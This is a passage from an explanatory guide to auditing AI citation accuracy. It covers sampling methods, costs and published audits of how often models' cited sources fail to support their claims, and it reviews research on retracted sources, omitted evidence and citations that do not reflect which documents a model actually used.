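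If the checker flags 10% of the pairs when its false alarm rate is supposedly 13.1%, the correction formula gives a true rate below zero. In a small sample this may be chance, but in a large one it means that the checker's assumed error rates don't fit the text. The result is harder to interpret when the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that monitor automated transaction agents, found that the correction fails in this case. The batch may contain no errors, or the checker may have missed them all, and only human labels can show which is true.

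Comparisons between two systems are especially risky, because the checker may be more accurate on one system's writing than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example from biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of a judging model, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did noticeably better with Qwen's.

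Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The interval is this wide because the correction divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and when that difference is near zero, small errors are magnified. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference with its own interval, stating how many human labels were used to estimate it, and weakening the conclusion when the difference is small. For citation audits, this means measuring the checker's error rates on each system's reports before ranking the systems.

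### A two-stage audit

The most dependable way to avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere is to have people read a sample of the text being audited. In a two-stage audit, the model first sorts all the claim-source pairs into those it flags and those it passes. People then read a random sample from each group without knowing which group a pair came from.

Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 pairs. People read 50 of the flagged pairs and find 22 (44%) unsupported, which suggests about 88 among all 200. They also read 100 of the 800 pairs that passed and find 7 (7%) unsupported, which suggests about 56 more. The estimated total is 144 in 1,000, or 14.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 19%.

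People read 150 pairs in this audit, which takes 15 hours at six minutes each. Reading all 1,000 would take 100 hours. A simple random sample would need about 190 pairs to be equally precise, so sorting the pairs with the model first saves only about four hours. The larger benefit of sorting is the list of flagged pairs, where unsupported citations are six times as common as among the pairs the model passed.

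An inaccurate model wouldn't bias the estimate, because people judged a random sample of both groups. A poor model would, however, make the two groups more alike and the interval wider. On this text, the model caught an estimated 61% of unsupported citations (88 of 144) and wrongly flagged 13% of sound ones (112 of 856).

Auditors who read only the flagged citations would find at most 88 unsupported ones in this example and report a rate of 8.8%, missing the 56 among the citations that passed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* has the same weakness in its check of whether cited works exist, because the study accepted every citation that its verification program marked as real. That shortcut had worked on earlier data, but the paper reports that it failed on the new collection.

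The sample sizes should reflect where the uncertainty is. Each unsupported citation found in the sample of passes represents eight in the full set, while each one found in the sample of flags represents four. About 70% of the variance comes from the passes, even though people read twice as many passes as flags. If the model flagged only 20 pairs, people could read all 20 and spend the rest of their time on passes.

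Correcting the report requires more reading than estimating its error rate. After the audit, 150 flagged citations remain unread, and about 66 of them are probably unsupported. Reading them takes another 15 hours, or about 14 minutes for each unsupported citation. The 700 unread citations that passed probably include about 49 more, but finding those would take 70 hours, or nearly an hour and a half each. Most auditors would reasonably stop after reading the flagged citations, and should then report that an estimated 5% of the original citations are still unsupported and unidentified.

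### Planting errors to test the checker

An auditor can also test a checker during the audit by adding citations known to be bad. If the auditor mixes 40 unsupported claim-citation pairs into the 1,000 real ones and the checker flags 24 of the 40, its detection rate on these errors is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The auditor removes the planted pairs before calculating any result for the report.

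A few planted errors among the 150 pairs in the second stage can also show whether the human readers are tiring or accepting any source on the right topic. The readers should know that the audit includes planted errors, but not which pairs contain them. If a provider updates its model halfway through a long audit, testing the checker on the same planted errors again can show whether it has changed.

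The errors have to be hard enough to be informative. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used 19 kinds of error, including wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerated numbers and claims that mix true and false parts. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the negated claims. Verma's wrong pages were much harder to catch, so a useful set also includes claims paired with the wrong passage of the right document, and claims with one added detail that isn't in the source.

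Writing the errors with a language model is quick but unreliable. Verma tried this before settling on simple substitutions, but the model often changed text belonging to other citations or introduced unrelated defects. With either method, a person has to confirm that each altered citation fails.

The unaltered citations also need checking. In the study with 19 kinds of error, the researchers altered about 60% of the claims, but only 18% of the pairs passed the final check for factual support, so roughly half of the unaltered citations must have failed too. An auditor who assumed they were sound would have counted many correct flags as false alarms.

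Planting errors takes less work than searching hundreds of passed citations for real failures, but it can't replace checking a sample of those citations, which may contain errors that nobody anticipated.

### What the checking costs

Human reading is the main expense. In 2023, Liu and colleagues paid annotators $1.00 for each search-engine answer with citations, which took about four minutes and was equivalent to $15 an hour. Those were short answers, and a lawyer or doctor would cost several times as much. At the same hourly rate and six minutes a pair, the options for 1,000 pairs compare as follows:

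| Method | Pairs people read | Hours | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every pair | 1,000 | 100 | $1,500 |
| Two-stage audit | 150 | 15 | $225 |
| Two-stage audit, then the remaining flags | 300 | 30 | $450 |

The model usually accounts for a much smaller share of the cost. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests programs that verify citations, puts the price of a single model call at cents per entry, so 1,000 entries cost tens of dollars. Agents that use search tools cost two to five times as much without a proportional gain in accuracy. Conventional database tools cost a fraction of a cent, but they can't judge whether a source supports a claim. Checking support costs more when sources are long, because providers charge by the amount of text a model reads.

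More expensive models aren't reliably better at checking citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight models. At June 2026 prices, the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. Opus scored highest at judging factual support, but the differences between the models were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini cost about twice as much as the cheapest model and scored highest at judging whether a source was relevant. These prices will soon be out of date, and the test used a single artificial report, so a short trial on the auditor's own material is a better guide to choosing a model than price.

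False alarms often cost more than the model. A person needs six minutes to dismiss each one, which costs $1.50 at the rate above. The 112 false alarms in the example would cost $168 if people read every flag, probably more than the model itself. A more expensive model that halved them without missing more errors would be worth up to $84 extra per 1,000 pairs. *HALLMARK* finds that model checks are worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common, or where people review the flags before anyone acts on them.

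## What published audits have found

Published rates of unsupported citations range from under 4% to over 90%. Some systems cite better than others, but much of the variation comes from differences in what each audit counted as a failure, how much of each source its checker could read, and how strict the checker was.

In one of the first large audits, Liu and colleagues had people check answers from four AI search engines in 2023. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the systems have changed so much. Later audits cover far more text and mostly use a language model to check the citations.

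### Working links, unsupported facts

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues published an audit of 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its sources and tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the linked page was on the sentence's topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
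|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
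| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the clearest gap between relevance and accuracy. Its links worked and nearly always led to a page on the right topic, but more than half of its citations failed the fact check.

The results for the three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, are less certain because these models produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions. The paper reports 130 questions, but the success rates of all 14 models fit 30 questions per model and can't come from 130. If each model had 30 questions, Pixtral Large's score is based on five reports.

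Onweller and colleagues suspected that models make more mistakes when they have more sources to combine. To test this, they limited how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make for each report. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
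| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of about 42 percentage points, which it writes as 42%. This is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original pass rate and Claude lost 28%. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout.

### How far to trust the decline

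The decline for Claude may be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each limit, but 80.0% could be 4 of 5 and 57.9% could be 11 of 19. With samples that small, the 95% intervals would be about 38–96% and 36–77%, which overlap heavily. The steady downward trend across seven limits is weak evidence of a real effect.

GPT-5.4's decline is too large to dismiss this way. Its first figure could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of which passed, but its last must come from at least 120 to be consistent with the link and topic scores reported beside it. Even so, GPT-5.4 passed 47.7% of the time in the main test, where the leading models made 73–211 tool calls, compared with 17–37% in this test when its limit was 70 calls or more. The two tests evidently differed in something besides the amount of searching, perhaps the questions.

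The checker may also have missed support in the cited pages. The relevance check covered only the first 5,000 characters of each page (roughly 800 words), and the paper doesn't specify whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, any fact past that point would have counted as absent. Longer searches might then lower the pass rate by turning up more long documents, even if the citations were just as good.

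Backward attribution, which also assigns a citation to the uncited sentences before it, could have a similar effect. If a model that searches more also writes longer passages between citations, each source must support more sentences. This would lower the fact-check score but barely change the topic score, because neighboring sentences are usually on the same topic. The published results show this pattern.

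The fact check's pass rule may have raised the scores instead. It passes a citation if the facts are "supported or consistent" and fails it if they are absent, so a source that doesn't conflict with the claim could pass without supporting it. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 of the model's judgments by hand while calibrating the check, but they don't report how often they agreed with the model.

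A person could resolve much of this by reading 50 of GPT-5.4's failed citations in full and noting which sentence each link directly follows. Until someone does, the audit is good evidence that working, relevant links often don't contain the facts they are cited for, and weaker evidence that more searching makes citations worse.

### Citation accuracy and unsupported statements

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions. More than half were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The rest came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

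GPT-5 divided the answers into statements and compared each one with every source the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. The roughly 80,000 judgments produced two rates. Citation accuracy, also called citation precision, is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. The rate of unsupported statements is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

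| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The rates can differ because a system may give few citations, most of them accurate. Perplexity's results are still hard to explain. Its average report had about six citations, roughly 3.5 of them accurate, and about seven relevant statements. Of those statements, 2.5% had support, or about one supported statement in every six reports. Nearly all the accurate citations would therefore have to be attached to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant, such as introductions.

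Other figures also look doubtful. GPT-5 deep research scored exactly 87.5% on three of the audit's eight measures and 12.5% on a fourth, a surprising coincidence across 303 questions. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text, and the abstract's range of 40–80% fits the lower figure. The judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples. The audit suggests large differences between systems, but the individual percentages are weak evidence.

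### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open models unsolved biomedical research questions and tools for searching databases such as PubMed. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to a record that didn't exist. An initial count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary download failures as missing records.

A language model, GLM-5.1, then judged the citations that did exist. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. In one unsupported case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91%, but linked to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model's text named the correct trial.

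The 15.9% includes only citations with no support. If the audit had required full support, 62.6% would have failed. But GLM-5.1 read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partly supported claims may have full support in the body of the cited paper.

The 15.9% of citations found to have no support seems to depend less on the use of abstracts than on the choice of judge. When a judge read the full text for 149 citations, it still found no support for 16.1%, although with a sample that size the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 found no support for 10.6% of the citations, and people without biomedical training who checked a sample flagged fewer than the models did.

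Both judges ranked the three models in the same order. GLM-5.1 judged 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's citations, 20.2% of Qwen3.6's and 56.7% of its own to be unsupported, but the last figure is based on only 97 citations.

Jeong found a much higher rate of unsupported citations in reference answers that a language model had written to help with grading. Almost all the cited papers existed, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations didn't support their claims. Anyone who used such answers as a key for testing a citation checker would mark many correct verdicts as wrong.

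### Whole answers fail more often than single statements

The same text can look much better or worse depending on the unit an audit counts. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Their program, called SourceCheckup in an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), writes the medical questions and scores how well the sources support the models' answers.

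Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. The share of unsupported statements can be lower, because a single one is enough to count the whole answer. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported, but only about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

An answer fails if any of its statements is unsupported, so longer answers fail more often. If 10% of statements were unsupported and the failures were independent, about 52% of seven-statement answers would contain at least one. At GPT-4o's 30% failure rate, independent failures would put at least one unsupported statement in about 83% of five-statement answers. The actual rate for whole answers was lower, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers, unless the answers were very short.

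### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are probably the AI-written summaries most people see most often. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into short claims, 98,020 of which they could check. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compared each of these claims with all the readable pages its overview cited.

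One audit of AI-written overviews found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. In about 42% of the overviews, every claim was supported.

The true rate could be lower. The researchers didn't read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every claim marked as missing or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other failures were weather claims. Google's overviews give live forecasts, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

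But the true rate could also be higher. People checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims that the model had labeled as clearly supported, and they agreed with 19 of the labels. That sample is too small to rule out thousands of unsupported claims among the 82,933.

An audit later in the year found far more failures. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the 3,481 AI Overviews that appeared (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). HallOumi, a program built to check AI-written text against its sources, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could judge. In one overview, Google advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

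HallOumi was stricter than the human labelers. Their labels differed on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases HallOumi rejected a statement the person had accepted. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported, with an interval from 45% to 69%. That estimate excludes factual claims without a citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements.

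In Xu and colleagues' audit, the pages supported 94.8% of claims on health topics. Google's system may have changed between April and September, but four differences between the audits could also explain much of the gap:

- **Questions:** Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which produced only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a test of medical chatbots, which averaged 44 words and often included several details about a patient.
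- **Size of the pieces:** Xu and colleagues split overviews into single facts, while Agnoli and colleagues' statements averaged about 41 words.
- **Sources:** A claim passed Xu and colleagues' check if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for that statement, so a fact with the wrong link would pass the first audit and fail the second.
- **Checker:** Xu and colleagues used a general language model that, in their small sample, erred only by being too generous. HallOumi mostly erred by being too strict.

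Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes. Agnoli and colleagues' matching rule is more relevant to a reader who clicks a link to confirm the sentence beside it. Xu and colleagues' rule better shows whether Google found the information somewhere in its sources.

### One set of claims, three judges

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims that each cited one YouTube video. Three language models then judged every claim from the same transcript, title, description and upload date, so differences between their verdicts come from the choice of model.

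| Judge | Lowest unsupported rate in any subject | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 18.7% |

The three judges received identical claims, evidence and instructions, but GPT-5.2 rejected two to three times as many claims as the other two. It labeled 60–66% of the claims it rejected as overstated, while the others mostly rejected claims with specific details that the video's text didn't contain. If each judge had audited a different product, the products would have appeared to differ greatly in quality.

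GPT-5.2's judgments matched one human annotator's on 94% of a sample and another annotator's on 82% of a different sample. In the second sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator had accepted.

All three rates may be too high because the judges didn't have the videos. On a smaller set designed to be half supported and half unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash judged 62.6% of claims supported when it also had the video. This suggests that about a quarter of the claims counted as unsupported had support on screen or in something else the transcript missed.

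### Errors in human-written articles

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way. "Quotations" here includes any statement attributed to a source.

The rate of major errors, where the source seriously conflicts with the claim or doesn't support it at all, was 8.0%. In one early example, the sources cited for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, didn't mention the condition. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up another 7.8%. Error rates showed no sign of improving between the 1980s and 2022.

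Even these human-checked rates depend on the method. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reviewed 28 studies and estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. When Jergas and Baethge reanalyzed the same studies for the newer paper, the rate was 17.0%. Some studies had reported only the number of references, but authors often cite one reference several times. The new analysis estimated how many quotations those references represented, which increased the denominator and lowered the rate.

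The human figure of 8.0% is hard to compare with Jeong's 10.6–15.9%, though both roughly measure citations with no support. The human figure comes mostly from peer-reviewed articles whose authors chose what to write about, while Jeong's models were answering unsolved questions. Trained readers checked most of the human citations, and language models reading abstracts checked the others. The 16.9% also includes some accurate claims that cite a review instead of the original study, and most AI audits would pass these.

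None of these audits had the same checkers assess human-written and AI-written articles on the same topics without knowing which was which, so they don't show which kind is better sourced. They do show that zero errors would be a stricter standard than medical journals have met.

### What holds up across the audits

The table gives failure rates, so the pass rates above appear here as their complements.

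| Audit | What it checked | What counted as a failure | Checker | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences from four AI search engines | Citations together don't fully support the sentence | People | 48.5% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence–source pairs in reports by 14 models | Facts absent, contradicted or uncertain | Language model | 23–76% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations from five deep research agents | Source doesn't support the statement | GPT-5 | 21–50% |
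| Jeong | Biomedical citations from three models | Title and abstract give no support, even partial | GLM-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.9% or 10.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | Medical statements by GPT-4o with web search | Sources don't support the statement | Program, with doctors checking a sample | about 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single facts in AI Overviews | No cited page supports the claim, or pages conflict | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% |
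| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in health AI Overviews | None of the statement's own pages supports it | HallOumi, corrected | 43.3% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Claims citing one video | Transcript and other text don't support the claim | Three language models | 3.7–18.7% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotations in medical articles | Any error, or a major one | People | 16.9%, or 8.0% major |

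Averaging this column or ranking products by it would be meaningless. Comparisons within one audit are safer because the method stays the same. The clearest finding from these comparisons is that sources usually exist and are on topic much more often than they support the claim. Onweller and colleagues found this for all 11 leading models, with a gap of 19–48 percentage points between being on topic and supporting the claim. A gap that large would probably remain even if a fair number of verdicts were mistaken. Jeong found the same pattern in biomedicine with different models, questions and judges.

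Unsupported claims usually add information that the source doesn't contain, rather than contradict it. In Xu and colleagues' audit, claims that appeared on no cited page were 2.6 times as common as contradicted ones. In the video audit, contradictions made up only 4–19% of the failures for every judge used.

None of the audits found a system whose citations always supported its claims. Even under the most favorable assumptions, roughly 3–5% of claims were unsupported in the AI Overviews from trending searches and in the video answers, and the rates for long research reports were mostly much higher. Newer models may do better, but a reader with a 100-claim summary can expect at least a few unsupported claims unless someone has checked it.

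## What a supported citation does not prove

Even if a summary's cited sources fully support every claim, the summary can still repeat a source's error, leave out evidence against its conclusion, or cite pages that the model didn't use to write it. Finding these problems takes other kinds of checking.

### Sources that are wrong or out of date

The Eastmere press release supported a claim that was false from the start. Finding such an error requires independent evidence, which pages that copied one another can't provide. Sources that were once sound but have since been retracted, replaced or amended are easier to catch, because publishers keep records of these changes.

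A journal retracts an article when it no longer stands behind the findings. Copies often stay online unchanged, so a checker who reads one will still find full support for the claim. Language models rarely identify retracted articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model wrongly classified 82–88% of them as not retracted.

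Their training data may be part of the reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in a widely used collection of scientific papers. In a sample of 145 of those in the collection, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in it.

Looking up each cited paper detects retractions much better than asking a model. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, the research catalog OpenAlex flagged 392 as retracted. More than half of the 397 were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have cited the paper legitimately, to discuss its retraction.

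*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that allows for this:

score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

According to the paper, a system that cites broadly can be expected to score about 0.998 simply because retractions are rare. Retractions are concentrated in disputed and fraud-prone subjects, so a high average is weak evidence that a summary on one of those subjects avoids retracted sources. A summary with 20 supporting citations, one of them retracted, would score 0.95 even if the retracted source was the trial behind the recommended dose.

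### Gaps in the record of replacements

Laws, contracts and technical standards also go out of date when a newer document replaces them. A record of replacements can reveal this, but such records often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested models on answers that each cited one of 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both versions, but an incomplete record of replacements led them to miss outdated documents.

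The incomplete record lacked 24 of the replacements and listed the standards they replaced as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each model caught.

| Model | Texts alone | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
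| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models also lost catches when the researchers deleted a different random set of 24, half of which overlapped with the first.

The warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 answers citing a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Gemini wrongly flagged 6 of these when it had only the texts, none when it also had the incomplete record, and 6 again when the warning was added. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

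An auditor can catch more replacements with the same material by having a program look up each document in the record and a model compare the texts without access to the record. In this test, a lookup in the incomplete record would have caught the 24 replacements still listed there, and Gemini caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts, for a total of 47 out of 48. When Gemini was given the incomplete record, it caught 25. The drawback of separating the two checks is that a person has to dismiss the false alarms.

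A new version of a technical standard usually repeats much of the old one, so comparing texts may work less well for other kinds of documents. An amendment to a contract, for example, can look nothing like the contract. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. The date in the claim also matters. A tax law that has since been replaced is still the right source for a claim about the 2019 tax rate if it was in force that year.

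### Evidence that the summary leaves out

A summary might claim that a drug cuts relapse and cite a trial that found this, even though three larger trials found no effect. The citation would pass a support check, and rereading the cited trial wouldn't reveal the other three.

A reader may not be able to tell from the summary that evidence is missing. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives an example of an omission that researchers planted. A research agent had found a review and a study reporting that stimulating surroundings reduced signs of inflammation in mice. The altered text omits both and describes the search as mostly returning work on aging itself, so it reads like an honest account of a topic with little published research.

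Models also leave out evidence they already have. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts marked which of the passages retrieved for medical questions were relevant. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, cited 48.5% and 27.4% of the relevant passages. The omissions lost content, although some uncited passages may only have repeated cited ones. All the retrieved passages together covered 40.7% of the points that a good answer needed, while the passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% and those Llama-3.1-8B cited covered 22.1%. If a system logs the pages it retrieved, an auditor can look for omissions in the uncited ones first, without a new search.

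Some evidence suggests that models favor supportive citations over critical ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. Of the original sentences, 19% criticized the cited work or contrasted with it, compared with 10.7–17.2% of the replacements. The models replaced 12.5–31.1% of critical sentences with supportive ones, but only 3.6–7.6% of supportive sentences with critical ones.

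The models in that experiment received little more than the paper's title, the section heading and one sentence on each side of the gap, which often didn't show what the author objected to. A model given the text of its sources may produce more criticism. The result is a reason to check summaries for missing disagreement, but it doesn't show how much is missing.

### Undisclosed facts about a source

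A summary can also omit a fact about the source itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product on the strength of a review by a paid affiliate. The review does recommend the product, so the citation passes, but a reader would take it for an independent opinion. The paper's method asks four questions:

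1. Does the source have a relevant relationship with the subject, such as ownership or payment?
2. Does the summary adopt the source's claim?
3. Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
4. Does the summary disclose the relationship adequately?

There is a material omission if the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no. If the evidence doesn't answer all four questions, the result is "unresolved", so an auditor who finds no payment can't record the source as independent. If the reviewed page doesn't mention a payment, the auditor has to check ownership records, affiliate records or sponsorship disclosures elsewhere. A manufacturer's own page is a good source for a product's weight if the summary makes clear where the figure comes from.

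Zhou and colleagues tested only whether their program applies these rules correctly to invented records. No one yet knows how reliably people or models could answer the four questions about real pages.

### Searching for contrary evidence

A checker who reads only the supplied text can't find evidence that is missing from it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that grade other models' work, and describes newer systems that search for evidence before giving a verdict. An auditor can also search by hand for evidence on a summary's central claims.

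The auditor writes down what would count against the claim, such as a trial in which the drug did no better than a placebo, then searches for it without using the summary's wording or its list of sources. The auditor reads any contrary source as closely as a cited one. The result belongs in a separate column, because the original citation still supports the claim even if other studies disagree. In the example above, the search would change "the drug cuts relapse" to "one of four trials found that the drug cuts relapse". The auditor also has to count the studies that agree, since looking only for failures will make the summary one-sided in the other direction.

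Such a search can easily miss relevant articles. In the Spanish plume test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, five AI tools together found only 57 of the 102 known articles. A search that performed as well as the best tool would miss a single contrary article about 59% of the time without a university library login and about 20% of the time with one. Contrary findings may be harder to locate than the 102 articles, which all contained the same two-word phrase.

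Screening the results also takes time. Google Scholar returned 183 results for that phrase, which would take about six hours to read at two minutes each. Checking 60 claim–source pairs at six minutes a pair would take as long. A language model could do the first pass, but You and colleagues list cost among the open problems for judges that search, and they found that such judges did not consistently outperform simpler ones on existing tests. A search like this is worth doing for a claim that someone will act on, but rarely for a detail such as a company's founding date.

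### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation usually implies that the writer got the claim from the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal influence on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the text looks the same as if the model had used the document.

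Wallat and colleagues tested this by taking short phrases from Command R+'s answers, adding them to other passages, and asking the questions again. The model then cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The test also didn't measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the added phrases.

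*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added that comparison in a test of Qwen2.5-7B. With the added words, passages that the first answer had cited for something else were cited again 79–90% of the time. Without them, those passages were cited again 100% of the time, so the high rate came entirely from choosing passages the model had already cited. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the added words raised the rate from zero to between 2.9% and 14.8%, depending on the dataset.

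In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how this can happen. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, each once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of adding a citation. One question was "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a document stating that the capital is Kampala. Changing the signal at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though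 the question was identical in both runs.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the question and the document, and that it can happen in parallel with answering. The signal at the point where the model gave its answer was not among the most important for citing. They studied one small model on single-fact questions, so larger models may work differently.

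### How often models cite sources they didn't use

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often models answer from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original fact had used its memory. Six open models with up to 14 billion parameters answered from memory in 1.2–15.7% of the cases the method could decide. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for the other answers.

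The rate depended on how the researchers changed the fact. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the false year was 2–5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120–200 years off, perhaps because the model was less likely to repeat an implausible date.

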